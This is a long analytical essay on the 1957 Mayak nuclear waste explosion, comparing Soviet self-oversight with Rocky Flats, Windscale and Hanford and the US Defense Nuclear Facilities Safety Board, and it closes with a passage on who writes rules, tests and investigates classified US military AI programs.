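By the end of 2006, the study's researchers had lost track of 35 percent of the cohort, who had moved away or left no record. They had no confirmed cause for 11 percent of the deaths. These gaps weaken the results, but would bias the slope only if people with high doses were more or less likely than others to drop out. The researchers left out the evacuated villages in Sverdlovsk province because they had no regular access to the records there, and they did not study the people who cleaned up the site.

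### Radiation sickness and disputed death tolls

Mayak's doctors examined the nearest villages first, and doctors from the Chelyabinsk clinic examined another 2,055 people along the trace within ten months. They diagnosed no acute radiation sickness. Average white blood cell and platelet counts were lower than in unexposed people, but the averages were normal when doctors re-examined 491 of the first evacuees one to two years after the accident.

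A severe epidemic of radiation sickness would have been hard to miss, but doctors could have missed milder illness because they did not know their patients' doses, had few good medical records from before the accident and could not set up comparison groups in time.

Buldakov and colleagues also reported that, among the 1,054 people evacuated first and their children, infants under one died at a rate of 91 per thousand, compared with 52 in the control group. For children aged one to four, the rates were 13.7 and 3.3. The researchers called the differences substantial but found no link with dose, and they contradicted their own figures by writing in their summary that infant mortality did not increase. The group included few infants, so the difference could be due to chance, or to families losing their homes and livestock in October. A later study found no excess of infant deaths up to 1989,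 but it covered only families who had stayed on lightly contaminated land.

Popular accounts give much higher numbers of victims. One common figure is 66 cases of chronic radiation syndrome (also called chronic radiation sickness), often attributed to the explosion. Writers usually cite *Medical Management of Radiation Accidents*, a 2001 handbook that Guskova, the physician from Mayak, edited with two colleagues. But Akleyev and colleagues write that doctors recorded no cases among residents of the trace and 940 along the Techa, of which 899 were mild. *Chronic radiation syndrome among residents of the Techa riverside villages* (2012) likewise describes the illness as occurring mainly in Mayak workers and people from the river.

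The 66 cases therefore almost certainly did not come from the villages under the cloud, and the several chronic cases among the cleanup workers are too few to account for them. Kosenko and others doubted many of the 940 Techa diagnoses, so the 66 may be those that specialists still accepted after review, but this is a guess.

The claim that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness has weaker support. Writers usually cite a 2017 article on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru and a website about disasters, neither of which is a medical study. They attribute the deaths to the explosion, but the medical studies of the trace record no radiation sickness. The claim may have originated with Medvedev, who wrote in a 1976 article that hundreds had died.

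Two hundred deaths from cancer are more plausible, though mostly among people whom the cohort studies left out. The 4,847 soldiers and prisoners in the construction units, guard unit and camp near the tank received an average of about 93 roentgens. Their combined dose was roughly 4,500 person-gray, about 13 times the village cohort's 340 person-sieverts. Radiation protection specialists commonly assume that one sievert raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. On that assumption, the exposure that day would eventually have caused about 225 cancer deaths among the soldiers and prisoners, or about 160 if their organs received only 70 percent of the dose in the air. No published study has followed them.

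The television channel Sky History says on its website that the explosion may have caused thousands of cancer cases. Buldakov and colleagues estimated that the 270,000 people on less contaminated land each received under 14 millisieverts over 30 years. If all of them had received that maximum, the same assumption would give about 190 deaths. Adding the soldiers, the prisoners and the later cleanup would bring the total to around 600 deaths and perhaps 1,000 cases. Thousands of cases would require higher doses than anyone has published, or a higher risk per unit of dose.

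### Who could check the results

For more than three decades, everyone who could check the villagers' medical data worked inside the secret system. The Institute of Biophysics branch ran the clinic and, from 1967, a register of exposed people. Its 1975 conclusions were not published until 1990, so before then villagers had no findings to compare their own illnesses with.

Foreign scientists gained access in the 1990s. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl write in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (2025) that Russian researchers published preliminary results in an English-language journal in 1994, the year the U.S. Department of Energy began funding joint studies. A committee of American and Russian government agencies ran the program, and scientists from both countries reviewed its work. The European Commission paid for separate projects between 2005 and 2015.

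American and Russian staff in the joint program made the old records easier to use by setting up a system at the Chelyabinsk center to scan medical examinations, dose measurements, addresses and causes of death going back to 1951. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Russian Health Studies Program Peer Reviewed Publications and Outcomes* (2019) counts 355 papers from the whole program by the end of that year. The program's projects concentrated on the Techa, Mayak's workers and the closed city. None was only about the 1957 accident, but researchers later began to analyze its cohort together with the Techa's.

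American specialists provided an outside check by working on the dose calculations and publishing them with their Russian colleagues, and reviewers who did not answer to Mayak could question the methods. But the foreign scientists depended on the Chelyabinsk center for access to the people and their records. The Department of Energy also ran the American nuclear weapons complex, so it had its own stake in findings about the danger of low doses.

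The outsiders could not repeat some of the most important measurements, because the cerium-144 and zirconium-95 that gave people most of their external dose decayed long ago. Estimates of that dose still depend on readings that Soviet teams took in 1957 and 1958. A new survey could still check the strontium-90 map, because about a fifth of the strontium remains in the environment.

The Department of Energy ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its scientific reviewers recommended finishing five ongoing projects, including the dose and cancer studies of the Techa population, and publishing the results. In May 2024 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends dose limits used around the world, held a workshop in Vienna on the program's 30 years of work. Scientists from both countries took part, and the American statistician Dale Preston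 presented cancer results for the Techa and 1957 cohorts.

Those results matter because the researchers have now merged the two cohorts into one of 47,950 people. This should give a more precise estimate of the risk from long-lasting low doses, although the Techa's higher doses will dominate it. An estimate for the explosion alone would still require separating the two exposures. Rühm and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that many of the program's results had not yet been published. Their journal is collecting the papers, and one of the last talks in Vienna dealt with preserving the data in a Department of Energy archive. Adding the Sverdlovsk villages or tracing the soldiers will still require records held in Russia.

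## Whether an outside regulator would have made a difference

In 1957 the United States and Britain also let their weapons programs oversee themselves, and each had a serious accident within three weeks of the Mayak explosion. Plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats, near Denver, on 11 September, and a reactor burned at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, on 10 October. Self-oversight was normal then, so it alone cannot explain why tank 14 exploded while American and British waste tanks did not. The three countries differed much more in what they did afterward.

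### Three accidents in a month

The Rocky Flats plant shaped plutonium into bomb parts. Dow Chemical ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned it, wrote its safety rules and supervised Dow. Late on the evening of 11 September, plutonium scraps ignited by themselves in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which did little, and then water. The ventilation drew the fire into the exhaust ducts, where it destroyed the filters that kept plutonium inside the building. Later reconstructions estimated the release at roughly 11 to 36 curies, or about 160 to 510 grams of plutonium.

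Dow and the Commission investigated the fire themselves. The public learned of the fire, but found out that plutonium had escaped only after a second, larger fire at the plant in May 1969. Edward Martell, a chemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, then tested soil from outside the fence and found plutonium in it. The Commission attributed most of the contamination to leaking drums of waste oil. Martell had no authority over the plant, but he had a laboratory and could collect soil from public land and publish what he found, which nobody living near Mayak could have done.

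Windscale's two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority ran them, set their safety rules and inspected them. Neutrons caused energy to build up in the reactors' graphite, and staff released it from time to time by heating the reactor. During one of these operations in October 1957, some of the fuel caught fire. The designers had positioned the thermometers for normal running, so they did not show the hottest part of the core. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water over the next two days. About 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, along with other substances.

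Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, had directed the design of Britain's bomb and was a member of the Authority. Two of his colleagues on the committee were university professors. The committee finished its report in ten days. It found poor instruments, inadequate operating instructions and confused responsibilities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the report because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared it would help American opponents of that cooperation. Parliament received a shorter government account in November, which put part of the blame on the operators' judgment. The full report became public in January 1988. As late as 1983, official estimates of the radiation dose left out polonium-210, which the reactor had been making for bomb triggers.

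| | Rocky Flats | Mayak | Windscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 1957 | 11 September | 29 September | 10 October |
| Who investigated | Dow and the Atomic Energy Commission | A commission under the minister | A committee under a member of the Authority, with two professors |
| Public learned of the accident | Within days | 1989 | Within days |
| Public learned of contamination | 1970 | 1989 | Within days |
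| Limits on contaminated food | None | May 1958 | 13 October 1957 |

The Windscale milk ban is the most useful comparison with Mayak. Iodine-131 falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. It decays fast, so a ban had to come quickly. Britain had no limit for iodine in milk, so the Authority's health specialists worked one out over a weekend, with advice from government medical researchers. The police began telling farmers about the ban on the night of 12 October. It soon covered about 500 square kilometers and lasted until late November, and the farmers were paid for the milk they poured away.

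The operator set this limit and took the measurements itself, so no regulator played a part in Britain's response. But the Authority had to explain itself to farmers who owned their herds, to local newspapers and to members of Parliament. Mayak's managers had no such obligation, and food inspectors in the Urals waited seven months for limits.

The Windscale fire helped bring about Britain's first nuclear licensing law, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which followed further inquiries under Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI. The act required licenses for commercial reactors and led to an inspectorate that could attach conditions to the licenses. Parliament exempted the Authority, and with it Windscale and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, which designed the warheads. Windscale needed a license only from 1971, when a state-owned company took it over, and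 Aldermaston only from 1997.

### A board without the power to stop anything

The United States divided its civil and military programs in a similar way. In 1975 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave civil reactors to an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to what became the Department of Energy in 1977, which both ran and regulated them.

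After Chernobyl, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the US Department of Energy from outside. The law dates from 29 September 1988, almost nine months before the Soviet government admitted the Kyshtym accident, so that admission cannot have been a reason for creating the board.

Congress did not end self-regulation. The U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board* still refers to the secretary of energy as "operator and regulator" of these plants, and the board gives the secretary independent advice. Under another passage of the Code, the board may see any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work, although the safety of the weapons themselves is outside its functions.

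The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (1991) describes the board's powers. The board reviews the Department of Energy's safety standards, examines the designs of new plants, investigates accidents, holds hearings and can require reports. The energy secretary and the department's contractors have to cooperate. When the board recommends a change, it publishes the recommendation for public comment, and the secretary has 45 days to answer in writing. It sends warnings of imminent or severe threats straight to the president. But according to the Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor*, a trade newsletter, the department does not have to follow the board's advice. The 2014 U.S. Code also bars the board's design reviews from delaying or preventing the construction of a new plant.

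Investigation is therefore the only one of the four jobs Mayak kept to itself that the board can do in full. The board can also criticize the limits the department sets and check measurements, but it cannot stop work.

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board began work on 18 October 1989 and made 64 site visits by the end of 1990. In that time it issued seven sets of recommendations, and the energy secretary, James Watkins, accepted all of them. Several dealt with plants that were already shut. This gave the board more influence than its formal powers suggest, because Watkins wanted to restart three reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, and plutonium work at Rocky Flats, and the board could publish what it thought he should fix first. For Savannah River, it asked the Department of Energy to decide what qualifications reactor operators needed and then test whether they had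 them.

At Rocky Flats, the board was concerned that enough plutonium might have collected in the ventilation ducts to start a chain reaction, and it asked for a program to deal with it before work resumed. The 1957 fire had spread through the same kind of ventilation system, so 33 years of self-oversight had not kept plutonium out of the ducts. The department, not the board, had suspended plutonium work at the plant in 1989, after agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it that June over suspected environmental crimes.

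The department's own leadership did not dispute that conditions were bad. In December 1990 Watkins wrote to the president that safety analyses at many plants were out of date, flawed and inadequate. The board thought the most serious problem was that the department could not attract or keep enough technically qualified people to supervise its contractors.

### The ferrocyanide tanks at Hanford

Hanford, the American counterpart of Mayak, also ran short of waste tanks. In the 1950s its chemists added ferrocyanide to some of the waste to make the cesium-137 settle, so that the plant could drain the remaining liquid into the ground and reuse the space. This left a fuel (the ferrocyanide), an oxidizer (sodium nitrate already in the waste) and a source of heat (the cesium) in the same tank. Tank 14 at Mayak held the same combination, with acetate as the fuel.

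A scientist at the department's Pacific Northwest Laboratory reviewed the danger in 1984. His worst case, which he thought highly improbable, was an explosion equal to 36 tons of TNT, slightly more than the 5 to 30 tonnes that best fits the damage at Mayak. The department did not release his study until the summer of 1989.

GAO's *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990) disputed a 1987 environmental study in which the Department of Energy had assumed that the worst explosion would only break through a tank's filters. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) GAO's auditors concluded that the explosion would blow a large hole in the roof and the earth above it. They also thought that people outside the site could receive up to 7.3 rem from breathing the dust, though probably less. The hottest reading from any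 ferrocyanide tank was 57 °C, well below the 230 °C at which the mixture had reacted in a laboratory, the lowest temperature recorded for a reaction. But Hanford measured the temperature along a single vertical line in tanks 23 meters across, so a hot spot elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

Lippman (1990), in *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says*, reported on an investigation by the Energy Department's own Office of Nuclear Safety. It found that officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that Hanford's waste tanks could explode and had not told their superiors. A vice president of Westinghouse, which ran Hanford by then, called the investigation unbalanced and said that safety reports had mentioned the hydrogen in the tanks for years. If the warnings had not reached Washington by 1978, the official who assured Congress that year that waste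 could not explode may have believed it.

Hanford's neighbors also had reason to distrust the department. In December 1989 The Washington Post reported that a Senate committee had found officials made no major effort to warn people about radioactive particles escaping from the site. Six years after staff first detected the particles, a Hanford official had worried in an internal report about people's health and about the "extreme difficulty of defense in cases of litigation".

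The board took up the tanks within two months of starting work. Its members visited Hanford in December 1989 and sent three experts the following March. In DNFSB's *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (1990), dated 27 March, the board judged the probability of an explosion in the older tanks to be low and falling, because the waste was losing heat as its radioactivity decayed. It still asked for a study of the possible reactions, continuous monitoring, alarms in a place where someone could act on them, and a plan for responding to an alarm. Mayak had none of these for tank 14, apart from some gauges that had failed.

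Watkins accepted the recommendation in May, and his department sent a plan in August. The DNFSB rejected the plan in its second recommendation on the tanks, dated 11 October 1990, calling it "not adequately responsive". The board asked for thermometers at several points in each ferrocyanide tank, with alarms that would also go off if a thermometer failed. Under the department's schedule, Hanford would have taken two samples from each tank by September 1998, which the board considered much too slow. It also wanted an emergency plan to protect people on and off the site. Watkins accepted the new recommendation in December.

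Among the outsiders, Watkins's own advisory committee was more worried than the board. In July 1990 it told him that he must take the possibility of an explosion seriously and that Hanford's operating staff seemed unconcerned. Its chairman, John Ahearne, had attended Auerbach's 1979 briefing on the Soviet accident. The board's consultants found little cause for concern except in one tank that regularly released hydrogen.

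The more relaxed view proved right about ferrocyanide. In 1996 the board (DNFSB) accepted the department's finding that the compounds had broken down appreciably with age, and the department closed the issue that December. *Resolution of the Hanford site ferrocyanide safety issue*, a paper about the work, calls the hazard "a perceived problem" that took six years of study to resolve.

The six years of expense at Hanford were arguably justified even though the danger did not exist. The Mayak specialists who judged tank 14 stable without cooling and the Hanford contractors who thought their tanks safe both relied on calculations about waste that nobody had properly sampled. The Hanford contractors were right and the Mayak specialists were reportedly wrong, but no one could have known this without measuring. The board's pressure made the Hanford measurements happen on a firm schedule.

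Outside pressure also delayed the measurements needed to settle the question. After the GAO report, the department shut down the sampling program for the single-shell tanks, according to GAO's later testimony to Congress.

### The Soviet admission and the Hanford tanks

Neither of the board's recommendations on Hanford mentions Kyshtym. Their technical case came from American sources, mainly the 1984 study and the three experts' visit, and would have been the same without the Soviet disclosure.

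Kyshtym did figure in the political case for outside oversight. The Associated Press sent out Andrew Katell's dispatch *Thirty-Two Years Late, Soviets Admit To Huge Radioactive Blast* on 16 June 1989, and the department released the 1984 study that summer. In October, Senator John Glenn of Ohio raised the danger of explosions at the confirmation hearing for the board's members and told reporters that he wanted the board to examine the tanks. This is how the subject first reached the board. In December the Los Angeles Times printed *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989), an opinion article that used Kyshtym to argue for independent oversight of all the department's waste. Its claim that an explosion at Savannah River could release up to 100 times as much strontium and cesium as fell around Kyshtym was the writers' own calculation.

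Glenn compared Hanford with Kyshtym at a hearing on 31 July 1990, after the board's first recommendation and before its second. Leo Duffy, who ran the department's waste program, had recently visited Kyshtym and replied that Hanford was quite different because its waste was much cooler. American officials now had to explain their own tanks by comparison with the Soviet accident. The accident probably made senators and journalists more insistent, but the board's published reasoning did not depend on it.

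### The board in 2025 and 2026

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired (DNFSB, 2025). That left Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. Summers's term ended on 18 October, leaving Lee as the only member. Before he left, he planned to delegate some of the board's powers, including the power to require reports from the department, so that they could still be used without a quorum.

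GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that in 2019 Congress restricted members from staying on after their terms expired. This made the problem worse. The Exchange Monitor adds that a member may still stay to preserve a quorum, but the board had no quorum in October 2025. The president nominates the members, so an administration that finds the board inconvenient can weaken it by leaving seats empty. No evidence shows that these seats were left empty for that reason.

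The board's staff have kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions a report they sent the department that October on the plutonium building at Los Alamos. In 2026 they told a seismology conference about faults in the rock around an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists detonate explosives next to plutonium without starting a chain reaction. Officials had known of the faults since at least 1989 but had never established whether they could move in an earthquake. The board had written to the energy secretary about this in 2024. According to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026), the department replied that it was preparing an investigation, but the board's staff have seen no substantive action since. The board can only advise, so the department can delay acting on its warnings when it has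 other priorities.

The department's own supervision has shrunk at the same time. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that its federal staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, a loss of about 31 percent rather than the 37 in the headline. The losses included 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical to the work. Defense Daily, citing another GAO study, reported that the agency that makes the warheads had lost nearly 12 percent of its federal employees by early 2026, while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. An outside check matters most when the operator is losing its own inspectors, but the United States also lost some of its outside oversight in 2025.

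### Mayak after 1957

Mayak remained under its own ministry's oversight, so its later record shows how well the ministry learned from the explosion. The plant began dumping liquid waste into the Karachay bog in 1951, intending to use it for two or three years. In the spring of 1967, after a dry year, the water had receded from the shore and wind blew the exposed radioactive silt over the countryside.

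Estimates of the amount differ enormously. A peer-reviewed figure is about 0.2 petabecquerels (roughly 5,000 curies), and Wikipedia's article on the lake gives 185 petabecquerels (5 million curies), over 900 times as much. The contaminated area, up to about 2,700 square kilometers in published estimates, makes it possible to test them:

5,000,000 curies ÷ 2,700 km² ≈ 1,850 Ci/km²

5,000 curies ÷ 2,700 km² ≈ 2 Ci/km²

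The smaller figure must be roughly right. About a quarter of the activity was strontium-90, and most of the rest was cesium-137. The larger figure would mean an average of over 450 Ci/km² of strontium, as much as on the worst land of the 1957 trace, across an area more than twice the size of the zone the authorities had emptied. They would have had to clear dozens of villages, and no account describes such an evacuation. The smaller figure implies about 0.5 Ci/km² of strontium, well under the evacuation threshold of 2 Ci/km². The two figures differ by a factor of almost exactly a thousand, so someone may have read thousands of curies as millions.

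The 1967 dust was far less serious than the explosion, carrying less than a hundredth of the radioactivity that the wind spread in 1957, but the hazard was easier to foresee. Staff could see the lake's water level falling, and Mayak had already dealt with windblown contamination in 1957 and 1958. The ministry told the public nothing. Workers then began to cover the exposed shores, but Mayak did not finish filling in the lake until 2015.

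In 1983 the Soviet government created a civil nuclear inspectorate, Gosatomenergonadzor, to supervise nuclear power, but it did not oversee Minsredmash's weapons plants.

Chemical explosions in waste and process tanks continued after the tank 14 explosion. In April 1993 a tank at the Tomsk-7 plutonium plant in Siberia burst after staff added nitric acid to clean it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Waste Blast Revives Russian Fears*, the plant's director said that pressure had destroyed the tank within six minutes and that he did not yet know why. He spoke to reporters within days of the accident, which no director of Mayak could have done in 1957.

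### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a fission product. The levels were harmless, and nobody reported an accident. The French institute for radiation safety traced the air back and concluded that the release came from between the Volga and the Urals.

Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, combined readings from across the continent. They placed the source in the southern Urals and estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, slightly more than the Karachay dust. The cloud was almost entirely ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor would also have released iodine and cesium. The fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, and most plants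 wait much longer before dissolving it. This evidence pointed to a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, and Mayak is the only large one in the region. Mayak also had an order for a strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have required unusually young fuel. In 2020, a second team, led by Hopp and Steinhauser, compared stable ruthenium isotopes from air filters and found a mixture typical of power-reactor fuel, which rules out weapons plutonium production as the origin.

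In November 2017 Russia's weather service published readings from Argayash, a village about 30 kilometers from Mayak, where ruthenium-106 had reached nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. Rosatom, the state corporation that inherited most of Minsredmash's work, denied that there had been an accident at any of its plants. A commission it set up suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium power source had burned up in the atmosphere, but the International Atomic Energy Agency knew of no such satellite. Russian officials told an international group of scientists that inspectors from the civil regulator had found nothing abnormal at Mayak. The group did not agree on the source of the ruthenium.

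The evidence that Mayak was the source of the 2017 release is strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside Russia has examined the plant's records for that week. Mayak's civil work had a legal regulator by then, but this did not settle what had happened. Monitoring stations in other countries were much more useful. They had no power to inspect the plant or give it orders, but Rosatom could not switch them off, and within weeks their measurements showed that a large release had occurred. Europe had no network capable of this in 1957.

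### Sarov, December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026 five people died at the weapons laboratory in Sarov, the closed city where Soviet physicists designed their first bomb. The laboratory itself told the public at 9:01 the next morning, in a social media post that mentioned an "abnormal situation" during planned work, according to the Russian business daily *Vedomosti*. Two hours later the laboratory added that the site's production was non-nuclear and that staff had died. The regional branch of the emergency ministry gave the number of dead and reported normal radiation levels. Later that day the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, in *Самоподрыв заряда, 5 погибших* ("A Charge Detonates by Itself, Five Dead"), attributed the deaths to a powder charge that went off in a workshop for conventional munitions.

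Disclosure within half a day is a great improvement on 32 years. The death toll and radiation readings also came from a ministry that does not run the laboratory, though both answer to the same government. News' *Five die in accident at Russian nuclear institute* (2026) noted that nobody independent had verified these figures. On the day *Argumenty i Fakty* (AiF) reported that a commission had begun investigating the causes, the laboratory announced that the accident could not happen again. Its own inquiry was unfinished, so people had to take its word for this.

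The accident was also easy to disclose, since it involved no nuclear material. In August 2019, five scientists from the same laboratory died in an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. According to The Rio Times' *Five Die in Fire at Russian Nuclear Lab* (2026), Rosatom described the work as a test of a radioisotope power source. The military at first denied any release, while the nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation and then took it down.

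### What an inspector could have changed at tank 14

Outsiders have made the clearest difference through measurement. Martell's soil samples, the European air filters and the thermometers at Hanford all produced facts that an operator had missed or kept to itself. Outside measurement could also have mattered at Mayak before the explosion. An inspector would not have needed to understand nitrate chemistry to notice that the gauges in tank 14 were dead and that the cooling water was radioactive. New gauges would have cost far less than a new tank without reducing plutonium output, and Mayak's managers had shown on the Techa that they would act on a problem of that sort once they saw it. This is the strongest reason to think that an outsider might have prevented the disaster.

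Outsiders improve investigations mainly by publishing them. Penney's committee shows that people inside a program can find its faults quickly, but its findings did little to help anyone else because Macmillan withheld the full report. If the Soviet ministry had published its findings in 1957, Hanford's managers would have learned of the explosion risk from dried nitrate waste about three decades before the Department of Energy released its own study.

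The evidence on safety limits is weaker. An insider worked out the British milk limit, and it was a good one. Mayak had limits before the accident, but its managers raised them whenever a job required it. A separate body would have had less reason to raise them, though none of these cases is a direct test of this. In 1990 the American board was still asking the department to identify which standards applied at its most important plants.

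No outside body in any of these countries could order a weapons plant to halt in 1957, and the American board still cannot. The board has had the most influence over plants that had already stopped and whose operators wanted to restart them. A Soviet equivalent might have urged Mayak to fix its waste store before dissolving more fuel that October, but could not have required it.

Haste and shortages would have remained under any regulator. The Soviet Union built Mayak in a hurry, before it had tested the processes, and Britain pushed its reactors to make more bomb material than their designers had planned. Hanford put ferrocyanide in its waste because it was short of tanks. Mayak was short of nearly everything, including clean pasture and houses for the people it had to move. Ignorance, another cause, is harder to separate from self-oversight, because secrecy kept Mayak's specialists apart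 from the country's explosives experts.

An outside regulator would more likely have made a difference in the weeks after the explosion than in the months before it. Evacuating people and setting a limit for grain sooner would have needed no new science and reduced plutonium output very little. But this would have taken someone who had access to the first night's readings and whose job was to protect the villages. In the autumn of 1957, every official who had those readings was also responsible for running a plant.

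## What Mayak shows about oversight of classified AI programs

A classified AI program is one in which a government develops or uses artificial intelligence for defense or intelligence and keeps the details secret. The agency in charge can lawfully keep outsiders out, as Minsredmash could at Mayak. How closely such a program resembles Mayak depends on who does the four jobs that the Soviet ministry kept for itself: setting safety limits, measuring, investigating, and deciding whether work stops. Most public evidence concerns the United States, especially the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

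### Who writes the rules

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Patel's *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), it required agencies to list each year the AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights and safety. Oversight staff had to report annually to their agency heads and publish as much of those reports as they could. A companion document banned some uses of AI, including any that would remove humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The agencies drew up the lists of AI systems themselves and did not have to publish them.

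President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded the guidance attached to NSM-25. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for using it lawfully. It also has a classified annex. The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It gave a committee of the agencies that run national security systems the same 90 days to write, with the White House budget office, a policy for governing AI in those systems. Both policies were due by 3 September. As of early December, the press appears not to have reported a new weapons directive.

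The existing directive, from 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, points out that it does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, but all of them work for the department.

Specialists disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official under Biden, find more continuity than change. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial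 stance" than the administration took in 2025. The principles resemble Biden's, but the duty to list and report on high-impact systems is gone, and only the new governance policy could restore it.

A department can write good rules for itself. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, put into effect an instruction on AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code, and that teams must record which models they used. Mayak also had written limits, but its managers raised them when a repair required it.

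### Who tests the systems

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible both for deploying AI across the department and for making sure it is used responsibly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes this arrangement and gives the department's own count of 378 uses of AI as of February. In a 2022 review, GAO found that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects had left out classified ones, and the new count may leave them out too.

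The officer's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

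KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also questioned officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said its requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers about monitoring are a bad sign, because a system can work well in tests and fail later when conditions change. Monitoring can also fail, as it did at Mayak when the gauges on Tank 14 broke.

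The Pentagon has a stronger internal check on weapons. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee weapons testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on it. The director answers to the defense secretary, so by the definition applied to Mayak the Pentagon is still inspecting itself. But the director also reports to Congress, while no inspector in Minsredmash had a legal right to report to anyone outside the ministry.

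In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the testing office. The last row of the table follows from figures in GAO's review, as given in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

| Pentagon testing office | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programs on its oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per civilian position | 2.1 | 5.8 |

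The ratio leaves out military staff, so it overstates each person's load both before and after. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that the remaining staff had to take on programs in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to some test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and a reduction in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, as of February, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for fielding new weapons. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs, which suggests that current law does not guarantee it.

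A proposed military command for autonomous weapons could weaken this check further. A provision in the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would give the command its own budget and authority to run operational tests, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The army, navy and air force already have their own test agencies, which the central office oversees, so the provision would matter most if that office were too small to follow the new command's work. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that Congress might not back the plan.

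The agencies that will use the AI models are also designing the tests for them. Under Biden's memorandum, companies could volunteer their most capable models for testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, while the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department handled classified tests of cyber and nuclear dangers. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new policy brings testing in-house and makes it a condition of contracts. The defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard test methods to two White House officials.

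The NSA's tests may be better than a civilian standards body's, because the NSA knows more about attacking computers and can try a model on secret material that civilian testers would never see. But good tests don't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. Mayak's own laboratory found the contamination in the Techa River, and the radiochemical plant kept running.

### Who can investigate

Inspectors general audit federal departments from within and report to Congress. The law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others.

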